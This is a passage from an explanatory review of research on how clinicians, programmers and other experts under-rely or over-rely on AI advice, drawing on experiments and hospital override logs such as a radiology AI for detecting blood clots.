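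CheXpert is a 2019 model that reads only images, and a current system would probably beat more than 78% of these radiologists. If it could also read the clinical notes, the radiologists would lose some of their advantage, so the recommended split of cases is out of date. The errors in combining evidence may persist with a stronger model, because its information can overlap with the radiologist's just as much.

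### A dipstick and an AI with the same accuracy

The radiology experiment can't show whether participants gave the AI's advice little weight because it came from an AI, since none of them received equally good information from another source for comparison. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) made that comparison in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, with 372 Danish family doctors from about a fifth of the country's practices.

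The doctors assessed invented patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. A laboratory culture takes two to four days to confirm such an infection, so doctors usually rely on symptoms and a dipstick, a strip that reacts to signs of infection in urine, to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics. In each of six cases, the doctor read a description of the patient, estimated the probability of infection and said whether they would prescribe. They then saw a positive or negative result and answered again.

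The researchers randomly chose whether each doctor's result came from a dipstick or from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical records and the dipstick result to predict the laboratory finding. They gave both the same accuracy, with each flagging 80% of infected patients and clearing 60% of uninfected ones. They also asked the doctors to assume that the AI tool had clinical approval.

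Dipstick results moved the doctors' probability estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and AI results moved them by 7.6 points less, a reduction of 41%. Much of the difference came from doctors who hardly used the AI. Of the doctors who saw AI results, 34.1% changed their estimates by less than three points in most of their cases, compared with 6.7% of those who saw dipstick results.

Huang and colleagues linked the answers to national health records and found that these doctors tended to work in practices that used less technology, with more telephone consultations and fewer by email or video. They didn't differ noticeably from the others in age, sex, prescribing record or familiarity with generative AI. When asked what had influenced them, doctors who ignored the tool were more likely to mention distrust of it or its lack of transparency, while those who used it were more likely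 to mention its accuracy or the extra data behind it.

There are two possible defences of the doctors who discounted the AI, though neither fits well with what they did next. First, they knew the dipstick from years of practice but knew the AI's accuracy only as a figure in a survey, and some doubt about an untested tool is reasonable. Second, the AI drew on medical records, and the case descriptions already contained some of that information, such as the patient's other illnesses and current prescriptions. A careful doctor might therefore have treated the AI's result as partly repeating what the case description said.

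### Misreading negative results and counting one test twice

A negative result was more informative than a positive one. With this accuracy, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 80% ÷ 40% = 2, so it doubles the odds of infection. A negative result has a ratio of 20% ÷ 60% = 1/3, so it cuts the odds to a third. A doctor who starts at 50% should go up to 67% after a positive result and down to 25% after a negative one.

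The doctors handled this difference well when the result came from a dipstick. Their weights were 1.07 for positive results and 1.12 for negative ones, both close to the correct value of 1. With the AI, the weights were 0.87 and 0.55. A doctor who starts at 50% and applies those weights goes up to 65% after a positive result or down to 35% after a negative one, as if the two results were equally strong.

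Even the doctors who didn't ignore the AI gave its negative results too little weight, though they gave its positive results as much weight as positive dipstick results. General doubt about the tool would have weakened their response to both positive and negative results. Huang and colleagues think the doctors lacked a rule for interpreting the new tool. Medical training teaches that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, and the doctors apparently didn't work out from the AI's error rates that the same was true of its negative results. A doctor who understood the error rates but feared missing an infection could also have underreacted to negative results, although it would then be something of a coincidence that the two responses were equal.

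The misreading also affected treatment. After a negative result, doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds if the result came from the AI. After positive results, the source made no significant difference to prescribing.

In a second set of cases, the doctors saw both an AI result and a dipstick result, which always agreed. The researchers told some doctors that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and others that it hadn't. If the AI had made good use of the dipstick result, that result added no further information, so the first group should have changed their estimates less than the second. The table shows how much each pair of results should have changed the doctors' estimates of the odds of infection, and how much it actually changed them, averaged over the versions of the test.

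| | Correct change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive, AI had used the dipstick | × 2.4 | × 3.1 |
| Both positive, AI had not used it | × 4.2 | × 3.0 |
| Both negative, AI had used the dipstick | ÷ 4.7 | ÷ 4.1 |
| Both negative, AI had not used it | ÷ 10.7 | ÷ 3.9 |

Knowing about the overlap made almost no difference. After two positive results, the doctors adjusted too much when the evidence overlapped and too little when it was independent. Since they ignored an obvious overlap here, a subtle overlap with the case description probably doesn't explain why they discounted the AI earlier.

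Huang and colleagues compared cases with the same symptoms in which the same doctors saw a positive AI result either alone or with a positive dipstick result that the AI had already used. Prescriptions almost doubled when doctors also saw the dipstick result, although from a low level, because these patients had weak symptoms. More than three-quarters of the doctors said it was important to see the dipstick result separately, but fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the AI.

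Radiologists using a real model and Danish family doctors using an imaginary one thus made the same two mistakes. In the radiology experiment, the overlap had to be inferred from how the readings were correlated. The Danish doctors were told about it explicitly, so ignorance of what the AI had looked at can't explain why they neglected it.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Researchers can also test whether the source matters by showing experts their own work. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn did this with air traffic controllers in the 2010s. The controllers first resolved simulated conflicts between aircraft on their own. Later they saw the same conflicts again in disguised form, with advice that supposedly came from an automated system. The advice was either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different one.

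The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', but they still rejected a minority of them. An unfamiliar way of solving conflicts can hardly explain those rejections, since the solutions were the controllers' own. But some of the rejections may have had nothing to do with automation, because many conflicts have several safe solutions and a controller might choose a different one on another day.

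Some experts discount advice from anyone. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The researchers also gave forecasting questions to US national security professionals. They gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate, but they were also reluctant to take advice from people.

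The radiologists may therefore have given CheXpert little weight partly because they were reluctant to rely on any outside opinion. The Danish result is harder to explain this way, because the doctors readily accepted the dipstick. But they may not think of a dipstick as advice, because doctors order and read the test themselves.

### Doctors with chatbots

CheXpert and the Danish tool produced probabilities or verdicts, whereas a chatbot can explain a diagnosis at length if the doctor asks the right question. In a 2024 trial, 50 doctors worked through difficult diagnostic cases, and half of the doctors could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while doctors using it reached 76%. Doctors with only conventional reference sources scored 74%, so access to GPT-4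 improved scores very little.

Part of the 16-point gap probably arose because some doctors never received good advice from the model, not because they ignored it. When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they wrote a careful prompt and gave the model the whole case. The doctors wrote their own questions, and a doctor who asks a chatbot only about a drug's side effects doesn't see its diagnosis. The scores don't show how often doctors rejected a correct diagnosis and how often they never received one.

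Later trials were more encouraging. In one, 92 doctors had to decide how to manage patients as information about each case arrived in stages. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), a statement from the hospital involved, reports that doctors with access to the chatbot did better on several patient care tasks and spent more time on the cases. They also did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so that trial showed no sign that GPT-4 had a large advantage the doctors failed to use.

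Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes another experiment, in which 50 licensed doctors watched videos of actors describing chest pain. After making their own assessment, the doctors saw recommendations that a ChatGPT-based system had produced from the same conversations. They were willing to change their minds, and their assessments improved. Every doctor received a concrete recommendation about the case without having to think of a question, so this experiment is a better test of how doctors treat advice once they have it, though acting on a recommendation about an actor carries no risk.

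A meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, also cited by epocrates, found that when people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. It could still do better than the person alone, as the doctors with GPT-4 did by two points.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and doctors can get better AI advice than it gave. epocrates reports that o3, a later OpenAI model, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. If doctors still gained only two points from a model that strong, they would be missing far more of the possible benefit than in 2024.

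### Quiz players who rarely missed good advice

Experts don't always underuse AI advice this much. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised tournaments for 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the bonus rounds, each team agreed on an answer, saw its two AI teammates' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The question writers tried to make the questions hard for both people and AI.

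The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% they would have scored by always choosing the better of their two AI teammates' answers.

Gor and colleagues report that teams under-relied on AI in 3.9% of opportunities and over-relied on it in 1.7%. They define an opportunity in more than one way. On the simplest reading, teams missed a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases where their own first answer was wrong, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of cases where their first answer was right. Per 100 questions, teams would then have lost about two correct answers through under-reliance and fewer than one through over-reliance.

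Several things made the players' task easier than a radiologist's. In about half the cases, they had no answer or little confidence in the one they had, and they accepted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. Players without an answer had no judgement of their own to overvalue. Quiz answers are also easier to recognise than to recall, so a player who couldn't think of a name could often see that it fitted the clues. A radiologist who sees "40%" has no similar way to check it. The players also learned over the rounds. When their AI teammates disagreed, the share of cases in which they picked the right answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0%.

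The players missed correct advice much more often, 64.5% of the time, when they had a wrong answer and one of the AI teammates gave the same one. They took the agreement as confirmation. Gor and colleagues report that the strongest human teams were especially prone to this, but with only nine teams the link to skill is uncertain.

The tournament also had rounds in which whoever buzzed first could answer, and a wrong answer from an AI lost its team points. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game, and eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so. Together, those eight gained 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight. So these players could ignore a bad adviser as well as listen to a good one, but their timing was poor. About 73% of mutings came later than ideal, often after the AI had already lost points, and 18% came too early.

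### When the label made no difference

An October 2026 news report, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), described a randomised experiment in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a human specialist. The Danish doctors, by contrast, had changed their judgements 41% less when a result came from an AI.

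The experiment with Danish doctors compared AI with a familiar test, a dipstick, while the one with faculty compared it with a colleague. Doctors could easily trust a dipstick more than either an AI or another doctor's opinion, so both results could be right. Experts who treat AI and human advice equally may still give both too little weight. The national security professionals were reluctant to take advice from either people or an algorithm, and were less accurate as a result.

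The form of the advice probably matters too. A consultation is usually written about a particular patient, so an experienced doctor can judge whether the recommendation makes medical sense and rely less on who wrote it. The Danish doctors saw only the word "positive" or "negative" and a pair of error rates, so they had little except their opinion of the source to judge the advice by.

The experiments also measured different things. Adopting a recommendation is a yes-or-no decision, so it may not reveal a difference in belief. A doctor who is 70% sure of an infection and one who is 85% sure may both prescribe. In the Danish experiment, the source of a positive result made no significant difference to prescribing, so recording only those decisions would have missed much of the doctors' reluctance to use the AI.

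Growing familiarity with AI is a less convincing explanation. Many doctors will have used chatbots more since the Danish survey in late 2025, but the Danish doctors who knew generative AI were no more likely to use the diagnostic tool than those who didn't. The faculty may also differ from family doctors in ways unrelated to AI, such as how often they ask for and give consultations.

The choice of comparison and the form of the advice seem the most likely reasons for the difference. An experiment could separate the two by giving doctors the same information as either a bare result or a written consultation, and attributing each to an AI, a specialist or a laboratory. If doctors discounted the AI's bare results but not its written consultations, the form of the advice would be the main cause. If they discounted bare results from specialists just as much, the problem would not be specific to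 AI.

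## Experiments in which experts follow wrong advice or misjudge its value

The radiologists and family doctors who gave AI advice too little weight were mostly discounting good advice. Other researchers have deliberately given experts wrong advice and counted how often they accepted it. The experts, including some radiologists, accepted a great deal of it.

### Wrong suggestions on scans

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks, which guides the next steps in care. With each mammogram they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten mammograms, which made the system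 look reliable, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong but made almost no difference when it was right. Even the very experienced radiologists, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, gave the wrong category more than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

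Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the readings had no consequences. The experiment provides good evidence that radiologists can be misled, but little evidence of how often this happens at work.

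In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, both with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers, the last result is weak evidence that experts are unaffected by false alarms, but like the mammography experiment, it suggests that experience helps.

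The absence of a mark can mislead people too. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. The readers apparently assumed that unmarked images were clear. This test set also contained far more AI errors than would occur in routine screening.

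### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

A chatbot's advice is easier to ignore than a mark on a scan, because a doctor can choose not to ask for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

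Doctors with unaltered recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose recommendations included errors. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the second group got about 62% of those cases right. That is a large drop, but these doctors rejected or never read much of the wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average effect.

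All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Wrong advice still affected them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference measures the effect of getting some wrong advice instead of right advice, not the effect of having ChatGPT.

In a later trial, 72 doctors with AI training used ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that one group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. The trial tested both kinds of information together,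 but the ratings of individual recommendations seem more likely to have caused the difference. Participants who judged ages from photographs made almost no use of an overall accuracy figure, and doctors can't tell from such a figure which three cases contain errors.

Doctors don't seem to be more easily misled by AI than by human experts. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount either way.

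### Doctors who saw the outcomes and still believed the labels

None of these experiments gave the experts much chance to find out from results that the advice was bad. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, did so in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were doctors. They asked participants to imagine treating a rare disease, the fictitious Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug whose effectiveness was still unproven. Each doctor then saw 60 patients, one at a time:

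1. The screen showed a patient whom an AI had classified as either highly or lowly sensitive to the drug. Thirty patients had each label, in random order.
2. The doctor decided whether to give the drug.
3. The screen showed whether the patient had healed.

Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference in healing rates with and without the drug. The labels did not affect the chance of healing, which depended only on whether the patient got the drug, except in the second experiment, where the drug had no effect either.

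| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 105 | 118 |
| Patients healed with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients healed without it | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients given the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

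In the first experiment, the false labels led doctors to withhold an effective drug from some patients. About five of every 30 patients labelled as having low sensitivity failed to heal but would have healed if the doctors had treated them as often as the other patients.

The doctors' decisions also made the labels look true. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients healed, compared with 48% of the "lowly sensitive" ones, because more of the first group got the drug. To notice this, a doctor had to compare only treated patients, who healed 70% of the time under either label. In the second experiment, the two groups healed equally often whatever the doctor did, but the doctors still rated the drug 20 points higher for the patients labelled highly sensitive.

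The doctors gave almost the same ratings in the two experiments, although the drug worked well in one and did nothing in the other. Only the recovery rate of untreated patients differed, so the doctors seem to have paid little attention to those patients. A rating just below 70 is about what someone would give if they considered only how many treated patients got better. The nearly perfect rating of 51.0 in the first experiment is therefore probably a coincidence.

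The doctors' belief in the useless drug can't be attributed to the AI, since people often overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The classification explains only the gap between the two ratings, and it might have had the same effect without any mention of AI. In an earlier study by the same researchers, similar labels misled members of the public without being described as coming from an AI. In the first experiment, the doctors rated the classification's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but those who rated it higher did not follow it significantly more.

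Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels might have been reasonable, because the doctors knew nothing about the disease and were not told whether anyone had tested the AI. A doctor might well have assumed that it had learned from thousands of patients. The outcomes in the first experiment were also weaker evidence against the labels than they may seem, because a typical doctor treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, too few to rule out a real difference of 20 points. The outcomes in the second experiment were much stronger evidence against the drug, because a typical doctor saw about 34 treated and 26 untreated patients recover at the same rate.

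### Radiologists who made less use of the patient's history

An expert can also go wrong by neglecting information that the AI never had. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines this in radiologists who read chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI did not use the history. The researchers measured how close each reading came to a benchmark based on all the information.

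Without the AI, the history helped radiologists most in the cases where it was most valuable. When they also saw the AI's predictions, the pattern reversed, and they ended up further from the benchmark in those cases. They still worked actively on the cases, but they engaged less with the history and their readings stayed closer to the AI's predictions.

Even a perfect reasoner would gain less from the patient's history if the AI made the evidence from the image more precise, because the history would have less uncertainty left to remove. Suppose the image gives a radiologist four equally informative cues, the history gives two more, and the expected squared error is one divided by the number of cues. The history then lowers the error from 0.250 to 0.167, a gain of 0.083. If the AI extracts two further cues from the image, the history lowers the error from 0.167 to 0.125, a gain of 0.042,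 which is half as much.

The INSEAD researchers found that the actual reduction was about 2.6 times as large as the one they calculated for correct reasoning. In the invented example, a reduction of that size would more than cancel the history's contribution, so the radiologist would do slightly worse with the history than without it. The loss appeared in both clear and ambiguous cases, and among all but the most skilled radiologists.

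An expert who gives the AI too little weight, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did, can also neglect other evidence after seeing its advice. A radiologist may adjust their estimate only slightly towards the AI's figure, but then skim the notes and overlook a cough that points to pneumonia. Giving the AI the right weight wouldn't fix this, because the radiologist would still not have considered the cough. Overlooking the cough also matters more than an ordinary misreading of the image, because the AI can't correct for it.

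### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

Programmers can often test an AI's suggestion by running the code, so they should be well placed to judge its value. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this in a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 participants were experienced developers of open-source software (programs whose code is public) and had worked on their projects for five years on average.

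Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers logged the time they spent, including time on any changes a reviewer asked for, and recorded their screens so that the researchers could check that they followed the rules. The 246 tasks took two hours on average.

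Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts also wrongly predicted that AI would save time: economists forecast a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers forecast 38%.

The uncertainty range for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, so AI may have slowed the developers only slightly. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they perceived, which makes their misjudgement more certain than the slowdown. They could choose not to use AI on tasks where it was allowed, so if they had used it only where it saved time, they shouldn't have been slower on average. Some may have accepted the delay because AI made the work easier, but that wouldn't explain why they thought they had been faster.

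Developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now several generations old, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. In February, METR (2026) reported on a follow-up that began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though a small slowdown remains possible for both groups.

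Both estimates are probably too low, because enthusiasts avoided the experiment. Some developers refused to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two with it. METR concludes that AI had probably become more useful to developers by early 2026, but that the experiment provides very little evidence of how much.

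It is harder to say whether developers have become better at judging the benefit. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much. Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when the trial with the 16 developers was under way. They may be right, since they were different people from the trial's developers and did different work. But METR's staff, who knew about the gap between belief and measurement, gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey.

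A developer who finishes a task knows how long it took but not how long it would have taken without AI. The doctors in the drug experiment had a similar problem, because a patient who recovers after treatment may have recovered anyway. But the doctors also saw untreated patients, while a programmer who uses AI for everything has no tasks done without it to compare.

### How one profession can make both mistakes

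Radiologists gave too little weight to a real model's probabilities in one experiment and followed false BI-RADS categories in another. The same people with the same habits could produce both results. For example, an expert might give the AI half the weight it deserves and act when disease is more likely than not. If the AI gives two patients a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 9, the expert triples the odds of disease instead of multiplying them by nine. This raises their estimate from 20% to 43% for the first patient, so they reject the advice, and from 40% to 67% for the second, so they accept it. If the first patient turns out to be ill and the second healthy, a researcher will record one case of under-reliance and one of over-reliance, although the expert underweighted the AI both times.

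In a case where the advice is wrong, a researcher can observe over-reliance but never under-reliance. The choice of cases therefore does a lot to determine which mistake an experiment finds. The main experiments with doctors differed in this and in when the advice appeared:

| Experiment | When the advice appeared | How often it was wrong | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Mostly together with the case | As often as the real model | Too little weight on the AI, and overlap ignored |
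| Huang and colleagues | After a first answer | At stated error rates | Less weight on the AI than on a dipstick |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Before the rating | 12 of the last 40 cases | Many wrong suggestions followed |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | When the doctor chose to look | 3 of 6 cases in one group | Some wrong diagnoses followed |
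| Vinas and colleagues | Before the treatment decision | Labels carried no information | Labels followed despite the outcomes |

The number of errors that experimenters plant affects whether the advice looks harmful overall. The inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time after a right suggestion and 20% after a wrong one. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the last 40 mammograms, their overall score would be about 62%. If only 5% were wrong and the radiologists responded the same way, it would be 77%. If they would have scored 70% alone, the advice would lower their score in the first case and raise it in the second. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, described by Sánchez, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Some of those radiologists may well have followed wrong AI advice,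 but not often enough to cancel the benefit.

The scoring method also affects how much automation bias a study reports. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, counts any answer that matches the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone.

Experts who judge a case before seeing the advice have their own answer to hold on to. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics (DBMI), describes research in which doctors became more likely to defer to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially if a language model's explanation came with it. Even a simple pointer may have this effect. The North American radiology society reports that doctors may rely too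 much on an AI that marks a specific area of an X-ray (RSNA, 2024). The Danish family doctors had all answered before seeing the advice, which may be one reason why so many barely changed their answers.

Experts who judge a case before seeing the advice also look at the case twice, and the second look can change their answer regardless of the advice. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) points out that this affects the 35 radiologists who read the same 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. Any change in their accuracy combines the effects of the advice and the second look.

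Feedback can help when it shows clearly who was right. The quiz players learned the correct answers as they played, and became much better at choosing between two AI teammates that disagreed. The doctors in the drug experiment saw outcomes that depended partly on chance and partly on their own decisions, and they learned little.

An expert's confidence also affects how far they move toward the AI's advice. Kovach and colleagues examined the cases in Agarwal and colleagues' radiologist data where the AI gave a fairly definite probability, above 66% or below 33%. Radiologists moved furthest when the AI contradicted an extreme first opinion, and less when their first opinion was in the middle, much as the people judging photographs did. Day-to-day variation in readings may explain part of this, but the pattern suggests that the same radiologist can give the AI too little weight when unsure and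 too much when it contradicts a confident reading.

The harm from either mistake depends on whether the AI is better than the expert. The 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that people working with AI did on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, and in experiments where the AI was better than the person, so that overriding it would be expected to lower accuracy on average.

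In medicine, the case for following AI advice is getting stronger. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites reports that language models outperform doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests and recommending treatment. On tasks where that is true, a doctor who accepts half of the AI's wrong advice may still do better than one who rejects half of its right advice, because the AI is right much more often than it is wrong.

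## Records of overrides in working systems

Hospitals and companies that use AI keep logs of what the system recommended and what the expert then did, sometimes for tens of thousands of decisions. These are real decisions, whereas in most experiments researchers choose the cases and a mistake harms nobody. The logs show how often experts override AI advice at work, but they rarely show whether the overrides were right.

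### Why logs are hard to interpret

Agreement with the AI doesn't prove that the expert was right or that the advice influenced them. Logs also seldom include the expert's first opinion, which researchers would need to estimate weights like those from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

Judging an override requires knowing whether the AI was right, and the expert's own decision often determines whether anyone can find out. Suppose an AI flags 100 trucks as likely to break down. Technicians repair 40 of them and leave 60 alone, and 6 of the 60 break down. The technicians seem to have been right in 90% of their overrides. But a repair usually prevents the breakdown, so the log can't show how many of the 40 repaired trucks would otherwise have broken down. If 4 would have, the technicians chose no better than chance, and 10% of the alerts were right. If 30 would have, the technicians picked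 out most of the trucks in danger, and 36% of the alerts were right.

This is the selective labels problem, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*). A label is the recorded outcome that researchers use to train or test a model. The problem is common wherever experts screen people or things. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses bail, where detaining a defendant hides whether that person would have returned to court.

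Researchers can try to estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases whose outcomes they know. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for doing this reliably. First, among cases with the same recorded data, the expert's choice must be unrelated to the outcome. This condition fails if a technician repairs a truck because of a strange noise that no sensor recorded. Second, experts must leave at least some cases of every kind alone, a condition that fails if technicians always repair trucks with a certain warning light. Unrecorded information like that noise is one of the best reasons to override an AI, so the method is least reliable for the overrides that most need checking.

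### An AI that looks for blood clots

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 lung scans that 389 radiologists interpreted at eight sites of a large hospital system between 2012 and 2024. Doctors had ordered every scan because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. The sites introduced an AI system at different times between August 2019 and July 2022, and 62,915 of the scans came after its introduction. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious image. Otherwise the radiologist sees a grey indicator.

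Radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it didn't. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative findings more readily than positive ones. But most patients have no clot, which by itself raises agreement on negative findings. The table shows the results per 1,000 scans.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found none |
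|---|---|---|
| **AI flagged a clot** | 89 | 17 |
| **AI found none** | 16 | 878 |

Radiologists rejected 17 flags and diagnosed 16 clots that the AI had not flagged, so they overrode it about equally often in each direction. Even if the AI had flagged scans at random, the radiologists would have agreed with about 90% of its negative findings.

It is also unclear how much the AI influenced the radiologists. They diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the AI was introduced and 10.3% afterwards, and the patients' death rate stayed roughly the same. The typical radiologist had almost always opened the scan before the alert appeared. The researchers had no AI predictions for the earlier scans, so they couldn't check how often radiologists would have agreed with the AI without seeing its findings.

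### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned from patients' outcomes which flags to believe, or they may have become more deferential to the AI. The rejection rates alone can't show which happened. Suppose 12 of every 100 flags are false alarms. Radiologists who rejected only those 12 would have the same rejection rate as radiologists who rejected 12 correct flags and accepted every false alarm.

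| | False alarms rejected | Real clots rejected | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 12 of 12 | 18 of 88 | 30 |
| Second year, after learning | 12 of 12 | 0 of 88 | 12 |
| Second year, after growing deference | 5 of 12 | 7 of 88 | 12 |

Learning gives the better result, but even deference could help patients here. For every 100 flags, radiologists who deferred would diagnose 11 more real clots and 7 more false ones than in the first year. More than 30% of people with an untreated embolism die, compared with fewer than 10% of those treated. The false diagnoses would also do some harm, because the blood thinners used as treatment can cause bleeding.

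Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that radiologists may also have accepted more flags to protect themselves from blame for a missed clot. Staff turnover is another possible explanation, because the average radiologist was active for only 1.7 years of the AI period. Many of those who read scans in later years were therefore not the ones who had rejected flags at the start.

The overall diagnosis rate is another reason for caution. If radiologists had begun to accept flags they would once have rejected, and nothing else had changed, the share of scans with a diagnosed clot should have risen by about two percentage points. No such rise is apparent, but the monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%, which could have hidden one. Specialists could settle the question by re-reading a sample of flagged scans from both years without seeing the original reports.

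### Differences between radiologists

Five years after the AI was introduced, the median radiologist rejected none of its flags, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Some of this spread is probably chance, because a radiologist who receives two flags and rejects one has a rejection rate of 50%. The least busy quarter of radiologists read a median of seven scans each with the AI, which flags about one scan in nine.

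Women rejected 11.6% of flags on average and men 18.0%, but the researchers compared several characteristics, so one difference of this size could be a coincidence. Experience had no clear relationship with agreement.

The system also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the image in an alert to look at it. Agreement was highest among those who looked at a moderate share of the alerts:

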